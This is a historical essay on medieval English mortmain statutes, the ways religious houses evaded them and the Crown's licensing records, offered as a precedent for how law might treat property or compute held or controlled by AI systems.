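# Mortmain law and Church landholding as a precedent for property held by AI systems

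## Undying landholders and what feudal lords lost to them

Mortmain, from the Old French for "dead hand", is the holding of land by a body that never dies, such as an abbey, a town or a company. Lawyers also use the word for the rules that restrict it. In England these rules began with a clause in the 1217 reissue of Magna Carta and lasted, in changing forms, until 1960. For the first three centuries they mainly affected religious houses, which held a great deal of English land until Henry VIII closed the monasteries between 1536 and 1540.

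Like an abbey, an AI system has no natural lifespan. If AI systems come to hold property, or a guaranteed supply of computing power, they could hold it indefinitely. English lawmakers dealt with such owners for more than seven centuries. Whether their experience applies to AI depends on what they objected to. The first objection was financial, since lords received payments when a landholder died and never received them from an abbey.

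### Land in return for service

In medieval England nobody below the king owned land outright. *Blackstone's Commentaries*, Tucker's 1803 American edition of the treatise that the judge William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s, describes how the king granted a manor to A, who granted part of it to B. B then held his land "of" A, A held "of" the king, and each owed service to the man above him. The most honourable service was military. The tenant of a knight's fee, a holding worth about £20 a year under Edward I, had to follow his lord to war for forty days a year if called. The tenant of half a fee owed twenty days. Later many tenants paid money instead.

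Besides the service, the lord was entitled to the feudal incidents, which were payments and rights arising from events in the tenant's life. Relief was the sum an heir paid to take up a dead tenant's land. It dated from a time when grants lasted only for one life, and lords kept charging it after land became hereditary. Until Magna Carta capped it, lords could charge any amount, and an exorbitant relief in effect disinherited the heir. In the translation in The National Archives' *Magna Carta, 1225*, the heir to a knight's fee pays 100 shillings (£5) at most, and the heir to a whole barony pays £100.

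If the heir was a boy under twenty-one or a girl under fourteen, the lord took wardship instead, which gave him custody of the child and the land. He kept the land's profits and owed no account of them. The original reasoning was that a child could not fight, so the lord needed the income to find somebody who could. The 1225 charter limited guardians to "reasonable" revenues and required them to return the land stocked with ploughs. Wardship also included the right of marriage, which let the lord choose the ward's spouse. A ward who refused a suitable match owed the lord whatever a jury thought the match was worth, and one who married without the lord's permission owed double. Lords sold these marriages. Blackstone considered the practice among the greatest hardships of the feudal system and could find no tolerable excuse for it.

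Escheat was the rarest incident and the largest. When a tenant died without heirs, the land fell back to the lord for good. The same happened after attainder, the legal stain that followed a judgment of treason or felony, because it "corrupted" the tenant's blood and nobody could then inherit through him. (The king kept a felon's land for a year and a day first.)

### The holder that never died

A lord received none of these from an abbey. When its monks died, the house elected or admitted others and went on holding the land, so no heir owed relief. The house was never under age, so the lord had no wardship, and it had no children for him to marry off. The land could not return to him for lack of an heir, because it did not pass by inheritance.

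Blackstone wrote in the first book of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (Project Gutenberg text) that the law treats a corporation's past, present and future members as one person, "a person that never dies", much as the Thames remains the same river while its water changes. A corporation also could not commit treason or felony. A monk could commit these crimes and be punished for them, but his attainder did not affect the abbey's title.

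Blackstone wrote two centuries after the last English abbey closed, and his theory of corporations was tidier than any that existed in 1217. Medieval donors tended to name a saint as the recipient. A gift to Ramsey Abbey went to God and St Benet of Ramsey, with the abbot and monks mentioned after. The effect on the lord was the same, because a saint would never leave a minor heir. Catholic Answers' *Mortmain* (2019) records that Norman lawyers called the kind of holder lords wanted an *homme vivant, mourant et confiscant*, a man who lives, dies and can forfeit. In France, religious bodies at one time supplied a knight to do the vassal's service for them.

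Lords still received some dues from monastic land. Monasteries went on paying feudal aids, the contributions that tenants made when a lord knighted his eldest son or married off his eldest daughter. From 1275 the rate was 20 shillings per knight's fee. An abbey might also take land that owed military service and continue to provide the knight or pay money instead. But many donors gave land in frankalmoin, or "free alms", under which the religious house owed prayers for the donor's family and little else beyond public burdens such as repairing roads.

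The lord's loss also depended on how the tenant made the gift. If the tenant remained between his lord and the abbey, the lord still had a mortal tenant and could still claim wardship of that tenant's heir. But the abbey now held the land and owed the heir only prayers for it. Bracton, the leading English legal treatise of the thirteenth century, conceded that lords in this position suffered a loss but denied that anyone had legally wronged them. The lords were not persuaded, and the statute of 1279 favored them.

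### One knight's fee over a hundred years

As a rough example, suppose a knight's fee yields £20 a year and is held of a lord who is not the king. If an abbey took the tenant's exact place in the feudal hierarchy and owed the same service and aids, the lord's income from the abbey and from the tenant would differ only in the incidents.

The £20, the 100-shilling relief and the age of majority come from the sources, as do two rules in the 1225 charter: an heir who has been in wardship pays no relief, and a widow normally has a third of her husband's land for life. The rest are assumptions. Four holders die in the century. Any heir who is a minor is a boy of eleven, so his wardship lasts ten years, and his mother lives and keeps her third throughout. His marriage sells for £20, one year's income, and prices stay flat.

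| Who holds the fee | Reliefs | Wardship | Marriage | Total | Share of the century's income (£2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family, no minor heir | £20 | none | none | £20 | 1% |
| Family, one minor heir | £15 | £133 6s. 8d. | £20 | £168 6s. 8d. | 8.4% |
| Family, two minor heirs | £10 | £266 13s. 4d. | £40 | £316 13s. 4d. | 15.8% |
| Abbey | none | none | none | none | 0% |

In the middle case the lord collects five times, from three reliefs, one wardship and one marriage. He collects none of these from the abbey. The wardship figures do not deduct the child's keep or the repair of the buildings, so they somewhat overstate the lord's gain.

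Relief, the incident with a fixed price, brings in little. Nearly all the money comes from heirs who inherit while still children. A lord could not predict this for any one family, but with fifty tenants he could more or less count on it. A single gift to an abbey might therefore cost him £20 over a century or £300, and he would not know which for a generation or two.

The table also leaves out escheat. If the family had died out halfway through, the lord would have recovered the whole fee, worth £1,000 over the remaining fifty years at the assumed income, which is more than all the other incidents combined. The king had more at stake than other lords. He could take primer seisin, a full year's profits, from an adult heir who held land directly from him, on top of the relief, which adds £60 to the middle case.

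### When an abbot died

When an abbot died, the patron, usually the founder's heir, took custody of the house's estates until it had a new head. This right, which the 1225 Magna Carta confirmed, was the closest equivalent to a feudal incident on monastic land. The Magna Carta Project, a scholarly commentary on the charter, has traced the patrons of 425 English houses. The Crown had 106 of them, bishops 27, earls 89, and barons and smaller landowners at least 203.

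This means the zero in the table is not quite exact, though it may be close. The money went to the patron, who was not necessarily the lord who had lost the knight's fee, and the sums may have been small. After the abbot of Chester died in 1184, the king's clerk took charge of the abbey's assets, which yielded little. Royal officers ran Walden Priory in Essex for over a year after its prior died in 1164 and reported no revenue.

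Patrons seem to have valued a say in choosing the next head of the house at least as highly. Walden became an abbey in 1190, and King Richard kept its patronage for himself. The baron Geoffrey FitzPeter, who thought the patronage was his, stood at the chapter-house door the next year and told the abbot that "you and your monks have disinherited me and mine". He harassed the monks for years until King John gave him the patronage. The monks wrote the chronicle that tells this story, so they may have dramatized parts of it.

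### What donors got, and why the land stayed

Donors did not regard any of this as a loss. When Hugh Mortimer died in 1180 or 1181, his family had a daily mass said for him at Wigmore Abbey, which he had founded and where he was buried. Every week the canons sang the office of the dead and gave bread and ale to the poor. On each anniversary of his death, a hundred paupers each received a loaf, two herrings and soup. Founders and their heirs could also expect hospitality from their religious house, and some could place an unmarried daughter or a younger son there. A monastery that controlled parish churches might let its patron install his own clerks in them, and Walden's founder had given it nineteen churches.

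So the houses benefited the poor as well as the families who endowed them. The problem was that the donor chose the gift and received the prayers, while much of the loss fell on his lord, who had no part in the gift.

Land given to the Church also seldom left it. Under canon law, the Church's own legal system, an abbot could sell his house's land only for a good reason, such as pressing necessity or a clear benefit to the house, and only with the consent of his monks and often of a superior. The collection of papal rulings that Gregory IX issued in 1234 has a title on the subject. Houses did sell, exchange and lease land under these exceptions, but little left their hands. Families sold land as their fortunes changed, and when the seller held it directly of the king, the Crown charged a fine for a licence, set from Edward III's reign at a third of the land's yearly value. The Crown seldom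 collected this fine from religious houses because they seldom sold.

Writers often call Church land "inalienable" because its owner was not free to sell it, but others could still take it. In 1208, during his quarrel with the pope, King John seized monastic property across England, and most houses paid to get theirs back. The prior of Meaux refused to raise 1,000 marks (about £667), with disastrous results for himself and his monks.

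### Why "dead hand"

Nobody is sure where the name "mortmain", or "dead hand", comes from. Sir Edward Coke, the judge whose *Institutes* began to appear in 1628, collected several guesses. He preferred the one that said land in such hands brought the lord no escheats, wardships or reliefs, just as a dead hand yields no service. Blackstone, in the Project Gutenberg text, preferred his own explanation to any of Coke's. The usual buyers were religious houses, and monks who had taken their vows were "dead persons in law", so land they held was in dead hands. Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Mortmain*, in the 1810 edition, traced the name to land becoming fixed for ever in a single dead hand, which emphasises that the land never changed owner.

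Blackstone's version fits only monks and others under vows. By 1391 Parliament was applying the same rules to guilds and town governments, whose members were legally alive. Coke's reading covers all of these groups and is closer to the complaint in the statute of 1279, which was that lords were losing services and escheats.

### Three ways an AI system might hold something

An AI system might own property in its own name, as an abbey did. The law today treats AI systems as things that people and companies own, so a legislature or a court would first have to make the system a legal person, which can own property, make contracts and sue. Like an abbey, it would leave no estate for anyone to tax or inherit, and it would never be a minor.

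An AI system might instead control property that legally belongs to a company or a trustee. A company already has the perpetual succession that Blackstone described, so an undying owner would be nothing new, but an AI system making the decisions would be. When an abbot died, a patron or the king had an opening to influence what came next. A company that takes its decisions from an AI system has no such opening unless its rules provide for one.

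A statute might instead guarantee the system a quantity of compute, meaning chips, data-centre capacity and electricity, without making it the owner of any hardware. The system would then hold a claim on a supplier or on the state. Lawmakers could forbid it to sell the claim, and they could also promise that nobody would ever take the claim away. Medieval abbeys faced something like the ban on selling, but they never had a promise that their property would not be taken.

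The medieval lord's question also applies to each of these arrangements. Which payments, and which chances for outsiders to step in, depend on an owner's death, and who loses them if the owner never dies?

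## The statutes of 1217 to 1391 and the ways round them

Between 1217 and 1391 English kings and parliaments tried several times to stop landholders giving land to religious houses. In Blackstone's account, the monks' lawyers found a gap in each law, Parliament closed it, and the lawyers found another, so that "new remedies were still the parents of new evasions", until Parliament finally won. The Encyclopaedia Britannica later copied his account almost word for word.

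Blackstone was a Protestant judge looking back at what he called "the times of popery", and he seems to have enjoyed both the monks' cunning and their defeat. The laws support some parts of his account better than others. He also left out the towns, which were banning gifts to monks well before 1217.

### Town bans

Gross (1907), in *Mortmain in Medieval Boroughs*, lists 25 town charters from England, Wales and Ireland that barred townspeople from selling, giving or leaving land to religious houses or clergy. The oldest, for Okehampton in Devon, dates from before 1162. Nine are older than the national rule of 1217, and twenty than the statute of 1279.

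A typical charter let a townsman "give, sell, and pledge" his land to anyone except monks. Six charters excluded Jews as well. Barons and prelates, as lords of the towns, granted most of these charters, and some protected their own interests. The abbot who granted Burton-on-Trent its charter in 1273 excluded every religious house except his own. At Wells and Chard the bishop could consent to a gift, and at Scarborough the townspeople could.

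The towns' main complaint was about tax. People who lived on a church's land inside a town usually claimed exemption from tallage, a direct tax that the townspeople paid jointly, so every gift to a monastery left fewer people to pay it. In 1276 an Oxford jury reported that the abbot of Osney had acquired property in the town and suburbs that yielded about £300 a year in rents and no longer paid tallage. The jurors estimated that this and other monastic property cost the other townspeople £46 13s. 4d. They were taxpayers with an interest in a high figure, but many other towns made the same complaint.

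The customs of Dublin and Waterford, written down in about 1300, also forbade citizens to give a religious house a rent from their property. If the rent went unpaid for long enough, the house could take the building. The citizens feared that much of the city would pass to the clergy, leaving heirs poor and the city with too few young men to defend its walls.

The feudal lord lost money because an abbey never died, but the townspeople lost money because its tenants did not pay tax. A mortal owner with the same exemption would have cost them just as much each year, although his exemption might have ended with him. Some towns on the Continent therefore let the Church keep land if it went on paying the town's taxes, and others made it sell to a townsman within a year. In 1262 the citizens of Hereford agreed that the bishop's tenants could trade free of toll unless they were merchants, and in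 return the bishop and cathedral clergy promised to acquire no more of the king's house-plots in the city.

Gross suggests that the town bans may have influenced the men who drafted the statute of 1279. His evidence is mainly that the bans came first and had a similar purpose, so the link is plausible but unproven.

### The charter of 1217

The clause in the 1217 reissue of Magna Carta was narrower than most of the town bans. It forbade a landholder to give his land to a religious house and then take it back as the house's tenant. If he did so and a court convicted him, the gift was void and his lord took the land.

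Suppose a knight holds a manor from a baron. He gives it to an abbey, which grants it back to him the same day. He farms it as before, but he is now the abbey's tenant, and the abbey is the baron's. When the knight dies, the abbey collects the relief or takes the wardship of his heir. The baron gets neither, because the abbey never dies and so never leaves an heir.

Blackstone thought the knight was really giving the manor away in two stages. In his view, a direct gift without permission already risked forfeiture before 1217, but ownership that lasted only a moment probably did not. Once the abbey was the knight's lord, it could find a pretext to take the land, such as a surrender or a supposed lack of heirs. Catholic Answers instead says the clause stopped lay landowners from using monasteries to avoid homage to a feudal lord, which they disliked owing, but did not affect land that a monastery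 kept for itself.

The wording favours the second reading, since the clause covers only land that goes to the house and comes back. Blackstone's version also depends on a general ban older than 1217, and his evidence for one is weak. He traced royal licences for such gifts back to the Saxons, a claim Catholic Answers doubts. He also cited the Constitutions of Clarendon, Henry II's 1164 statement of royal rights over the Church, but the passage he used concerns only advowsons, or rights to choose a parish's priest.

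Royal officials may soon have applied the clause more widely than it was written. An entry Gross cites from 1227–1231, in the rolls where royal clerks copied the king's letters, extends it to "any ecclesiastical persons". Blackstone, however, believed that it did not cover bishops.

### The lord's consent, 1259

At the Oxford parliament of 1258 the barons asked for something broader, complaining that monks were entering their fees without their agreement, so that they lost wardships, marriages, reliefs and escheats for ever. The next year the Provisions of Westminster, a set of reforms that the barons had pressed on Henry III, forbade religious men to enter anyone's fee without a licence from the lord of whom the land was held. A lord could now refuse a gift or charge for allowing it.

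The Statute of Marlborough re-enacted the Provisions in 1267 but left this chapter out, so the rule's status was uncertain. Blackstone went straight from Magna Carta to 1279. The episode does not fit his account very well, since the lawmakers had produced a remedy and then failed to renew it.

Blackstone described two ways monasteries got round the charter before 1279. One was to buy land from their own tenants. Under the charter the lord took any land given unlawfully, so if the abbey was already the lord, nobody else had a claim. The other was to take a lease for a thousand years or more, which in law was not a gift of the land. He also repeated Coke's compliment that religious houses always had "the best learned men that they could get" as their lawyers.

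### The statute of 1279

Edward I's statute, given in full in Fordham's *Statute of Mortmain, 1279*, closed both routes. According to its preamble, religious men had been entering "their own fees" as well as other people's, despite an earlier rule requiring the lord's licence. The king's draftsmen apparently treated that rule, which dates from 1259, as still in force. Services meant for the defence of the realm were being lost, and lords were losing their escheats.

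The statute forbade anyone, "religious or other", to buy, sell or receive land by gift, lease or any other title so that it came into mortmain. It also banned acquiring land by "craft or by wile". It made no exception for gifts that the lord had approved.

The penalty was forfeiture, enforced by the lords who had lost by the gift. The immediate lord had a year to take possession of the land. If he did nothing, each lord above him had six months in turn, up to the king. Suppose a tenant gave a priory a field on 1 June 1280, and he held it from a knight, who held from a baron, who held from an earl, who held from the king. The knight had until 1 June 1281 to take the field, the baron then had until 1 December 1281, and the earl until 1 June 1282, after which the right passed to the king.

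| Who may enter | From | Until |
|---|---|---|
| The knight | 1 June 1280 | 1 June 1281 |
| The baron | 1 June 1281 | 1 December 1281 |
| The earl | 1 December 1281 | 1 June 1282 |
| The king, if he must wait for all three | 1 June 1282 | no limit given |
| The king, under the clause on his own right | 1 June 1281 | no limit given |

The last two rows conflict because the statute is inconsistent. It lets the king take the land "straightway after the year is completed" from the date of the gift, if all the lords have been negligent for that year. On that wording, he could take the field on the day the baron's six months began. There is no conflict when only one lord stands between the tenant and the king, but each additional lord adds six months to the overlap. Blackstone's summary put the king after every lord had defaulted and did not mention the problem.

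Under the clause on the king, a lord's neglect counts only if the lord was an adult, in the country and out of prison. The clause does not specify what happened to the claim of a lord who was a child or overseas.

A lord who entered in time kept the land for himself and his heirs, so enforcement was profitable. On the previous section's figures for a knight's fee with one heir under age, entry brought the lord £2,000 over a century, about twelve times the £168 that the gift would have cost him.

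The lord might still choose not to take the land, perhaps because he had approved of the gift or his own family was buried in the priory. But the lord above him could then take it, so the priory was safe only if every lord in the chain and the king held back. If the king took the land, he had to grant it to new tenants who would owe him service for the defence of the kingdom. The lords who had failed to act got back their wardships, escheats and customary services, so they lost only the chance to take the land for themselves.

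The 1217 charter declared forbidden gifts of land to religious houses void. After 1279, according to Catholic Answers, a forbidden gift still transferred the land, and the religious house owned it until somebody entered to enforce the forfeiture. Much therefore depended on whether a lord heard about the gift and wanted to act.

The translations give different dates for the statute. Fordham has 15 November and *Edward I*, a collection of the king's statutes in translation, has 25 November, both in the seventh year of his reign. Edward counted his regnal years from 20 November 1272, so 25 November in the seventh year would fall in 1278 rather than 1279, and is probably a slip.

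Contemporaries also disagreed about whom the statute covered. Chroniclers wrote as if it applied only to monks, but Edward also applied it to the secular clergy (the bishops, cathedral canons and parish priests who lived outside monasteries). Some time before 1285 the clergy petitioned against this, arguing that "dead hand" in the statute should be read with the words "of the aforesaid religious" added, which would have limited it to the monks in the preamble. The king and his successors kept applying it to both groups.

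### Lawsuits nobody defended

Blackstone's story best fits the next device, the collusive recovery. Suppose Walter wants to give his farm to a priory in 1280. A gift would be unlawful, so the two sides arrange a lawsuit. The prior sues Walter, claiming that the farm belonged to the priory long ago and that Walter has no right to it. Walter offers no defence, so the court awards the farm to the priory. According to the court's record, the priory has recovered its own property rather than received a gift.

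Blackstone explained that the earlier statutes covered only gifts and other transfers between the parties, whereas a monastery that sued for land and met no defence took it by court judgment. The words "craft or by wile" in the 1279 statute look wide enough to cover such a judgment. But a monastery that had really lost land needed to be able to sue for it, and an honest claim that went undefended looked the same in the court record as a false one.

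By Blackstone's account, chapter 32 of the second Statute of Westminster (1285) required a jury to decide whether a religious house claiming land had a genuine right to it, even when the other side did not contest the claim. If the house had the right, it still recovered the land. If not, the land went to the immediate lord, or failing him to the next lord, and finally to the king. Parliament kept the lawsuit but required someone other than the two parties to examine the facts.

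The device survived the ban, and lawyers developed it into the "common recovery", which by Blackstone's time was a standard way for ordinary owners to transfer land. Blackstone credited the monks with inventing it.

### Crosses on the land

The next chapter of the 1285 act dealt with tenants who put up crosses on their land. The cross was the badge of the Knights Templar and Knights Hospitaller, military orders whose privileges protected them from many feudal demands. A tenant who displayed it could claim the order's protection when his lord demanded payment. The act punished this with the same kind of forfeiture.

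The person who gained most from this was a lay tenant who wanted to avoid his dues, so it is hard to see it as a monastery's trick to acquire land. The orders may have helped, since royal inquiries in the 1270s accused the Hospitallers of taking men under their protection so that the men could escape tolls. Local rules in Dublin, Waterford and Drogheda allowed the orders only one man, or one house, free of the town's ordinary tolls.

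### Quia Emptores, 1290

Quia Emptores (1290) was a law about selling land in general, though writers sometimes list it among the mortmain statutes. Before 1290 a landholder could part with land in two ways. He could let the buyer take his place under the same lord, or he could keep his place and make the buyer his own tenant, which is known as subinfeudation. Lords disliked subinfeudation because it could leave their old tenant with little land, while the buyer owed them nothing directly. The preamble in *Edward I* lists lost escheats, marriages and wardships as grievances, much like the barons' complaints about monks in 1258.

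The act let every free man freely sell all or part of his land, provided that the buyer held it of the seller's lord by the same services. It still applies in England and Wales. Because the act made selling much easier, Parliament added a proviso that it did not allow land to pass into mortmain. The proviso, which is the act's only direct connection with mortmain, left the ban of 1279 unchanged.

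The act did have two indirect effects. It made the manoeuvre banned in 1217 largely impossible, because an abbey could no longer take a man's land and grant it back by subinfeudation, to be held of the abbey for ever. Sales also stopped creating new lords, so the layers of lordship between tenant and king slowly disappeared. As they did, fewer people had a right under the 1279 statute to enter the land ahead of the king.

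### Uses

The longest-lasting device was the use, the ancestor of the modern trust. It separated the legal ownership of land from the benefit of it. Suppose Walter's grandson wants to support the same priory. He transfers a farm to three neighbours, whom lawyers called feoffees, and they agree to hold it for the priory's benefit. They legally own the farm and hand its profits to the prior every year. The priory gets the income but owns no land for a lord to seize.

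The three neighbours own the farm jointly, so when one dies the survivors keep it. The lord gets a relief or a wardship only when an heir inherits, and no heir does as long as somebody appoints new feoffees before the last one dies.

The weakness of this arrangement was that the priory had to trust the neighbours. If they kept the profits, the ordinary royal courts generally gave the priory no remedy, because the neighbours were the owners. The priory could turn to the chancellor, the king's chief legal officer, who might order the neighbours, as a matter of conscience, to keep their promise. Nearly all medieval chancellors were senior churchmen, and Blackstone thought this helped the monks.

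He went further and credited the monks with inventing uses. Devine (1984), in *The ecclesiastical contributions to the development and enforcement of the English feoffment*, disputes this and traces uses to lay landholders who wanted to escape the burdens of feudal tenure, including the ban on gifts into mortmain. Landholders also wanted to avoid the feudal incidents and to decide who would have their freehold land after they died, which the law did not let them do by will. A knight who conveyed land to friends for an abbey's benefit was evading the law himself, whatever part the abbey's lawyers played.

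Devine still gives the Church a large indirect role. Church courts appear to have enforced the promises behind uses before the chancellors did. Church lawyers also worked out a theory of how somebody could enjoy property without owning it. This suited the Franciscan friars, and feoffees held land for their benefit. Devine is cautious about where the idea began because relatively few cases survive and the early petitions to the chancellor almost never record how a dispute ended.

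The use matters for AI systems because it defeated a rule that applied only to whoever held the title. A law that only forbade an AI system to own property would not cover property that the system directed through a company or a trustee.

### The act of 1391

An act of 1391 extended the mortmain statutes to land held "to the use of" a religious house or other clergy, who benefited from the land without owning it. Anyone holding land this way had to get a royal licence by a set date, sell the land for some other use, or forfeit it. From then on, the statutes applied to such arrangements as they did to outright ownership.

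The same act dealt with churchyards. According to the extracts in Catholic Answers, parsons, vicars and other clergy had occupied land next to their churches with the consent of its tenants, turned it into churchyards, and had it consecrated under papal bulls. The Church thus gained control of the land without a formal gift or sale. Blackstone called this a "subtile imagination" and wrote that the clergy had bought "large tracts", but the extracts mention neither purchases nor large areas. They do mention parish burials on the land, so at least some of these churchyards were in ordinary use.

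The act also covered guilds, religious fraternities, and the mayors and commons of towns with a "perpetual commonalty". By 1391 towns had been complaining about monastic landowners for more than two centuries, and Parliament now treated the towns themselves as owners that never died. As with the monks, the act applied whether the corporation held the title or feoffees held it on its behalf.

### How well Blackstone's chase fits

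The intervals between the statutes varied widely. The statute of 1279 banned grants of land to the Church, the collusive recovery emerged as a way round it, and the act of 1285 provided a remedy six years after the ban. But 62 years passed between the 1217 charter and the 1279 statute, and 106 between the 1285 act and the statute of 1391. Blackstone wrote that the monks "did not long enjoy" the benefit of uses, but he did not say when they began using them. If they started soon after 1285, as his sequence suggests, they had that benefit for about a century.

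Blackstone also attributed a motive from his own period to the lawmakers. He wrote that the charter of 1217 responded partly to land ceasing to circulate "from man to man". This worry was common in the eighteenth century, but it does not appear in the barons' petition of 1258 or the preambles of 1279 and 1290, which complain of lost services and incidents. Daines Barrington, a lawyer of the same period quoted by Catholic Answers, thought that kings and barons before Henry VIII "had no notion" that stagnant property harmed the public.

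As a precedent, the medieval laws show lords protecting an income that depended on tenants dying. They are much weaker evidence that medieval lawmakers feared land becoming concentrated among permanent owners, although the people of Dublin and Waterford plainly did.

The statutes also don't show how often people used these devices. The chapter on collusive lawsuits suggests that lawmakers had heard of some, but a few notorious cases might have been enough to prompt it. The act of 1391 gave people time to license or sell land already held to uses, so Parliament presumably expected to find some, though the act doesn't indicate how much. By then a religious house could also ask the king for a licence and pay for it, which was simpler than any of Blackstone's devices.

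## What the licence records show about enforcement

The statute of 1279 made no provision for exceptions, but the ban was total for only about half a year. The king's chancery, the office that wrote and sealed his letters, then began issuing licences. *The Mortmain Licensing System, 1280-1307* (Brand, 2004) dates the statute to 14 November and puts the first licence within six months of it. *The Crown, Three Benedictine Houses, and the Statute of Mortmain, 1279–1348* (Jones, 1975) dates the first licence to 26 May 1280, six months and twelve days after Brand's date for the statute.

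One of the earliest licences, dated 10 June 1280, is in British History Online's *Calendar of Patent Rolls, Edward I* (1901). It let Thomas le Barbur, a London citizen, sell his house near the Shambles to John de Colecestre, once Henry III's almoner, "to the use of" the Franciscan friars. If the phrase had its later meaning, John was to hold the house for the friars' benefit, an arrangement called a use, which the mortmain statutes did not cover until 1391. Even so, somebody evidently thought it safer to have the king's permission.

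Small gifts needed permission too. Another entry on British History Online records a licence for Edmund, earl of Lancaster, to give a parson one acre towards building a chapel. A licence for a much larger holding, dated July 1292 and now in the Bodleian Library in Oxford, allowed Tiptree Priory in Essex to hold a house, 149 acres of land and four acres of wood.

### Two hundred acres near Bristol

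In 1330 St Augustine's Abbey in Bristol obtained a licence to acquire 200 acres from Edmund de Lyouns of Ashton. The case comes from *The Augustinian Canons in the Diocese of Worcester* (Nichols 2009), a study of nine houses of canons (priests living under a monastic rule).

An application for a mortmain licence began with a petition to the king. Chancery then sent a writ to a local official, often the sheriff or the escheator, who looked after land that fell to the Crown. The writ ordered an inquisition *ad quod damnum* ("to what damage"), in which the official asked a jury of local men whether the transfer would harm the king or anyone else.

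According to The National Archives' *Chancery*, a catalogue entry for 455 files of these inquiries, the official had to establish how the donor held the land, what service he owed for it and what it was worth each year. He also had to find out what other land the donor would still hold and how the gift would affect the donor's position. A man who gave away too much might no longer be able to pay his dues or serve on juries, and his neighbours would then have to do more.

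Edmund held his land directly of the king, for the service of a sixth of a knight's fee. The official valuation was only 2s. a year, because the abbey already shared the land and grazed its animals there all year. The king stood to lose a relief of 16s. 8d., a sixth of the usual £5, each time an heir would have inherited.

The official sent the findings back to chancery. If the king agreed to the gift, a clerk often wrote the order on the back of the inquisition, which then served as the warrant for the licence. The licence took the form of letters patent, an open letter under the king's seal, and chancery kept a copy on the patent roll. St Augustine's paid a fine of 40s., a term that covered fees for favours as well as penalties.

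Edmund had no lord but the king. Blackstone wrote that a donor who held land from another lord needed that lord's licence as well as the king's. The king's licence alone would have been poor protection, since the lord could still enter and take the land under the statute.

### How many licences

Brand describes the system as classic "red tape". It covered gifts from laymen, transfers between religious owners, and appropriations, in which a monastery that already chose a parish's priest also took over the parish's income. Lanthony Priory, outside Gloucester, needed a licence to acquire 24 acres from St Peter's Abbey in the town, although the land already belonged to a religious house.

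Clerks did not apply the rules evenly. In 1324 the small priory of St Sepulchre in Warwick exchanged property in London for a church belonging to the bishop of Exeter, and the roll records neither a licence nor a fine. Nichols suggests that neither was needed because both properties already belonged to the Church. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Brand's account or with Lanthony's 24 acres, and an oversight seems at least as likely.

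Sandra Raban made the fullest count of the licences, covering 1279 to 1500. Nichols reports her findings that the Crown issued few licences before about 1300, that they were neither rare nor hard to get by 1305, and that the number peaked around 1335. The nine houses in Nichols's own study had about a hundred licences between them, and only ten of those licences date from after 1400.

These totals depend partly on what one counts. In *The Impact of Mortmain Legislation on the Church* (1982), a chapter of her book, Raban included the few grants to towns, and royal gifts of land even when the clerk had not worded them as licences. She left out exchanges, gifts of cash and confirmations of land already in mortmain, and she counted pardons for illegal acquisitions separately. She thought that two scholars would never reach quite the same figures but ought to agree on the broad trends.

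The small number of licences in the statute's first twenty years is the best evidence that it held the Church back. Raban thought the Church had been buying land actively just before 1279, so the sudden shortage of licences suggests that buying slowed. She suggested, and Jones repeats, that licences may have been difficult to obtain or that religious houses may have been waiting for the law to soften. A third possibility is that they kept buying land secretly, without licences.

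### General licences

From about 1309 a religious house could get a general licence, which let it acquire land until the total reached a fixed yearly value. If a priory had a licence for land worth £10 a year and bought a farm that the Crown valued at £2 a year, it could still acquire land worth £8 a year. It also needed a separate letter for the farm, but this was normally free.

Raban counted 781 general licences between 1309 and 1377, only 33 of which carried a fine. Nichols found this odd, since Edward II's government is supposed to have introduced general licences because it was short of money. From 1312, however, religious houses could also count illegally acquired land against a general licence. This gave them a reason to admit to old purchases, which the Crown could then record.

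Officials often deducted more from a religious house's allowance than the acquired land was worth. Kenilworth Priory acquired property worth 20s. a year and lost 30s. of its allowance. In 1348 it acquired a house and some land worth 10s. a year, and the clerks declared its whole allowance used up. Nichols could find no consistent logic. Jones, drawing on Raban, suggests two reasons. The Crown may have suspected that local valuations were too low, and it may have wanted to use up the allowances quickly because it had little freedom to refuse or charge a religious house that still had one.

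If using them up quickly was the aim, it failed at the three fenland monasteries that Jones studied.

| House | Yearly limit | Granted | Used up | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spalding Priory | £20 | 1312 | 1391 | 79 |
| Thorney Abbey | £20 | 1314 | 1392 | 78 |
| Crowland Abbey | £20 | 1327 | 1398 | 71 |
| Spalding Priory | £10 | 1329 | 1391 | 62 |

A limit that took three generations to reach can't have restrained the monks much. But three of the four allowances ran out in 1391 or 1392 (fourth column), around the time of the act against uses, so the monks may have been using old allowances to legalise land whose income they already received.

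### What a licence cost

By the sixteenth century, according to Raban, the usual fine for a licence was about three years' income from the land. Land sold for about twenty years' income, so a licence added about 15 per cent to the price.

Earlier fines followed no such rule. St Augustine's paid 40s. for land officially worth 2s. a year. That was twenty years' income, roughly the price of the land itself. Perhaps the Crown did not believe the valuation. If the fine represented three years' income, the land would have been worth 13s. 4d. a year, more than six times the official figure.

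In 1358 Lanthony Priory paid £20, or one year and eight months' income, for a licence to acquire the manor of Elmore, which was worth £12 a year. Nichols calls this almost three years' income, apparently because he adds the £10 general licence that the manor used up, although that was an allowance and not money. The priory also paid half a mark (6s. 8d.) for a single house plot in Gloucester, but no fine is recorded for a much larger gift of land and rent at nearby Brockworth.

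A missing figure does not always mean that the licence was free. Cirencester Abbey obtained five licences between 1302 and 1304, and the rolls record that it paid for four of them, but not how much. Getting a licence also involved other expenses, such as having an inquiry held and a letter sealed.

The Crown came to treat licences as a source of money. Raban found heavy fines in years of crisis, including the last years of Edward I's reign and 1311–12. In the late 1390s Lanthony lent the Crown 100 marks in return for a licence to take over the income of three vicarages. Their combined value was 22 marks a year according to the licence and 80 according to a papal document. General licences may also have become more expensive. Nichols mentions no fine for Lanthony's 1328 licence, which had a limit of £10 a year, but in 1453 Lanthony paid £20 for one with a limit of £20 a year.

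### Fines instead of forfeiture

Cirencester Abbey tested the threat of forfeiture more thoroughly than any other house in Nichols's study. In 1313 the Crown listed 58 people from whom the abbey had acquired property without a licence, and charged it £200. The abbey later paid further fines, including £20 for taking over the church at Ampney. It kept all of its more than 130 illegal acquisitions, for which it paid £234 in total, or about 36s. each.

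Most of these acquisitions dated from the reign of Edward I, who took no action over them. One historian thought the canons had been slow to understand the licensing system. Nichols disagrees, and the licences of 1302 to 1304 support his view, since they show that the abbey knew how to apply.

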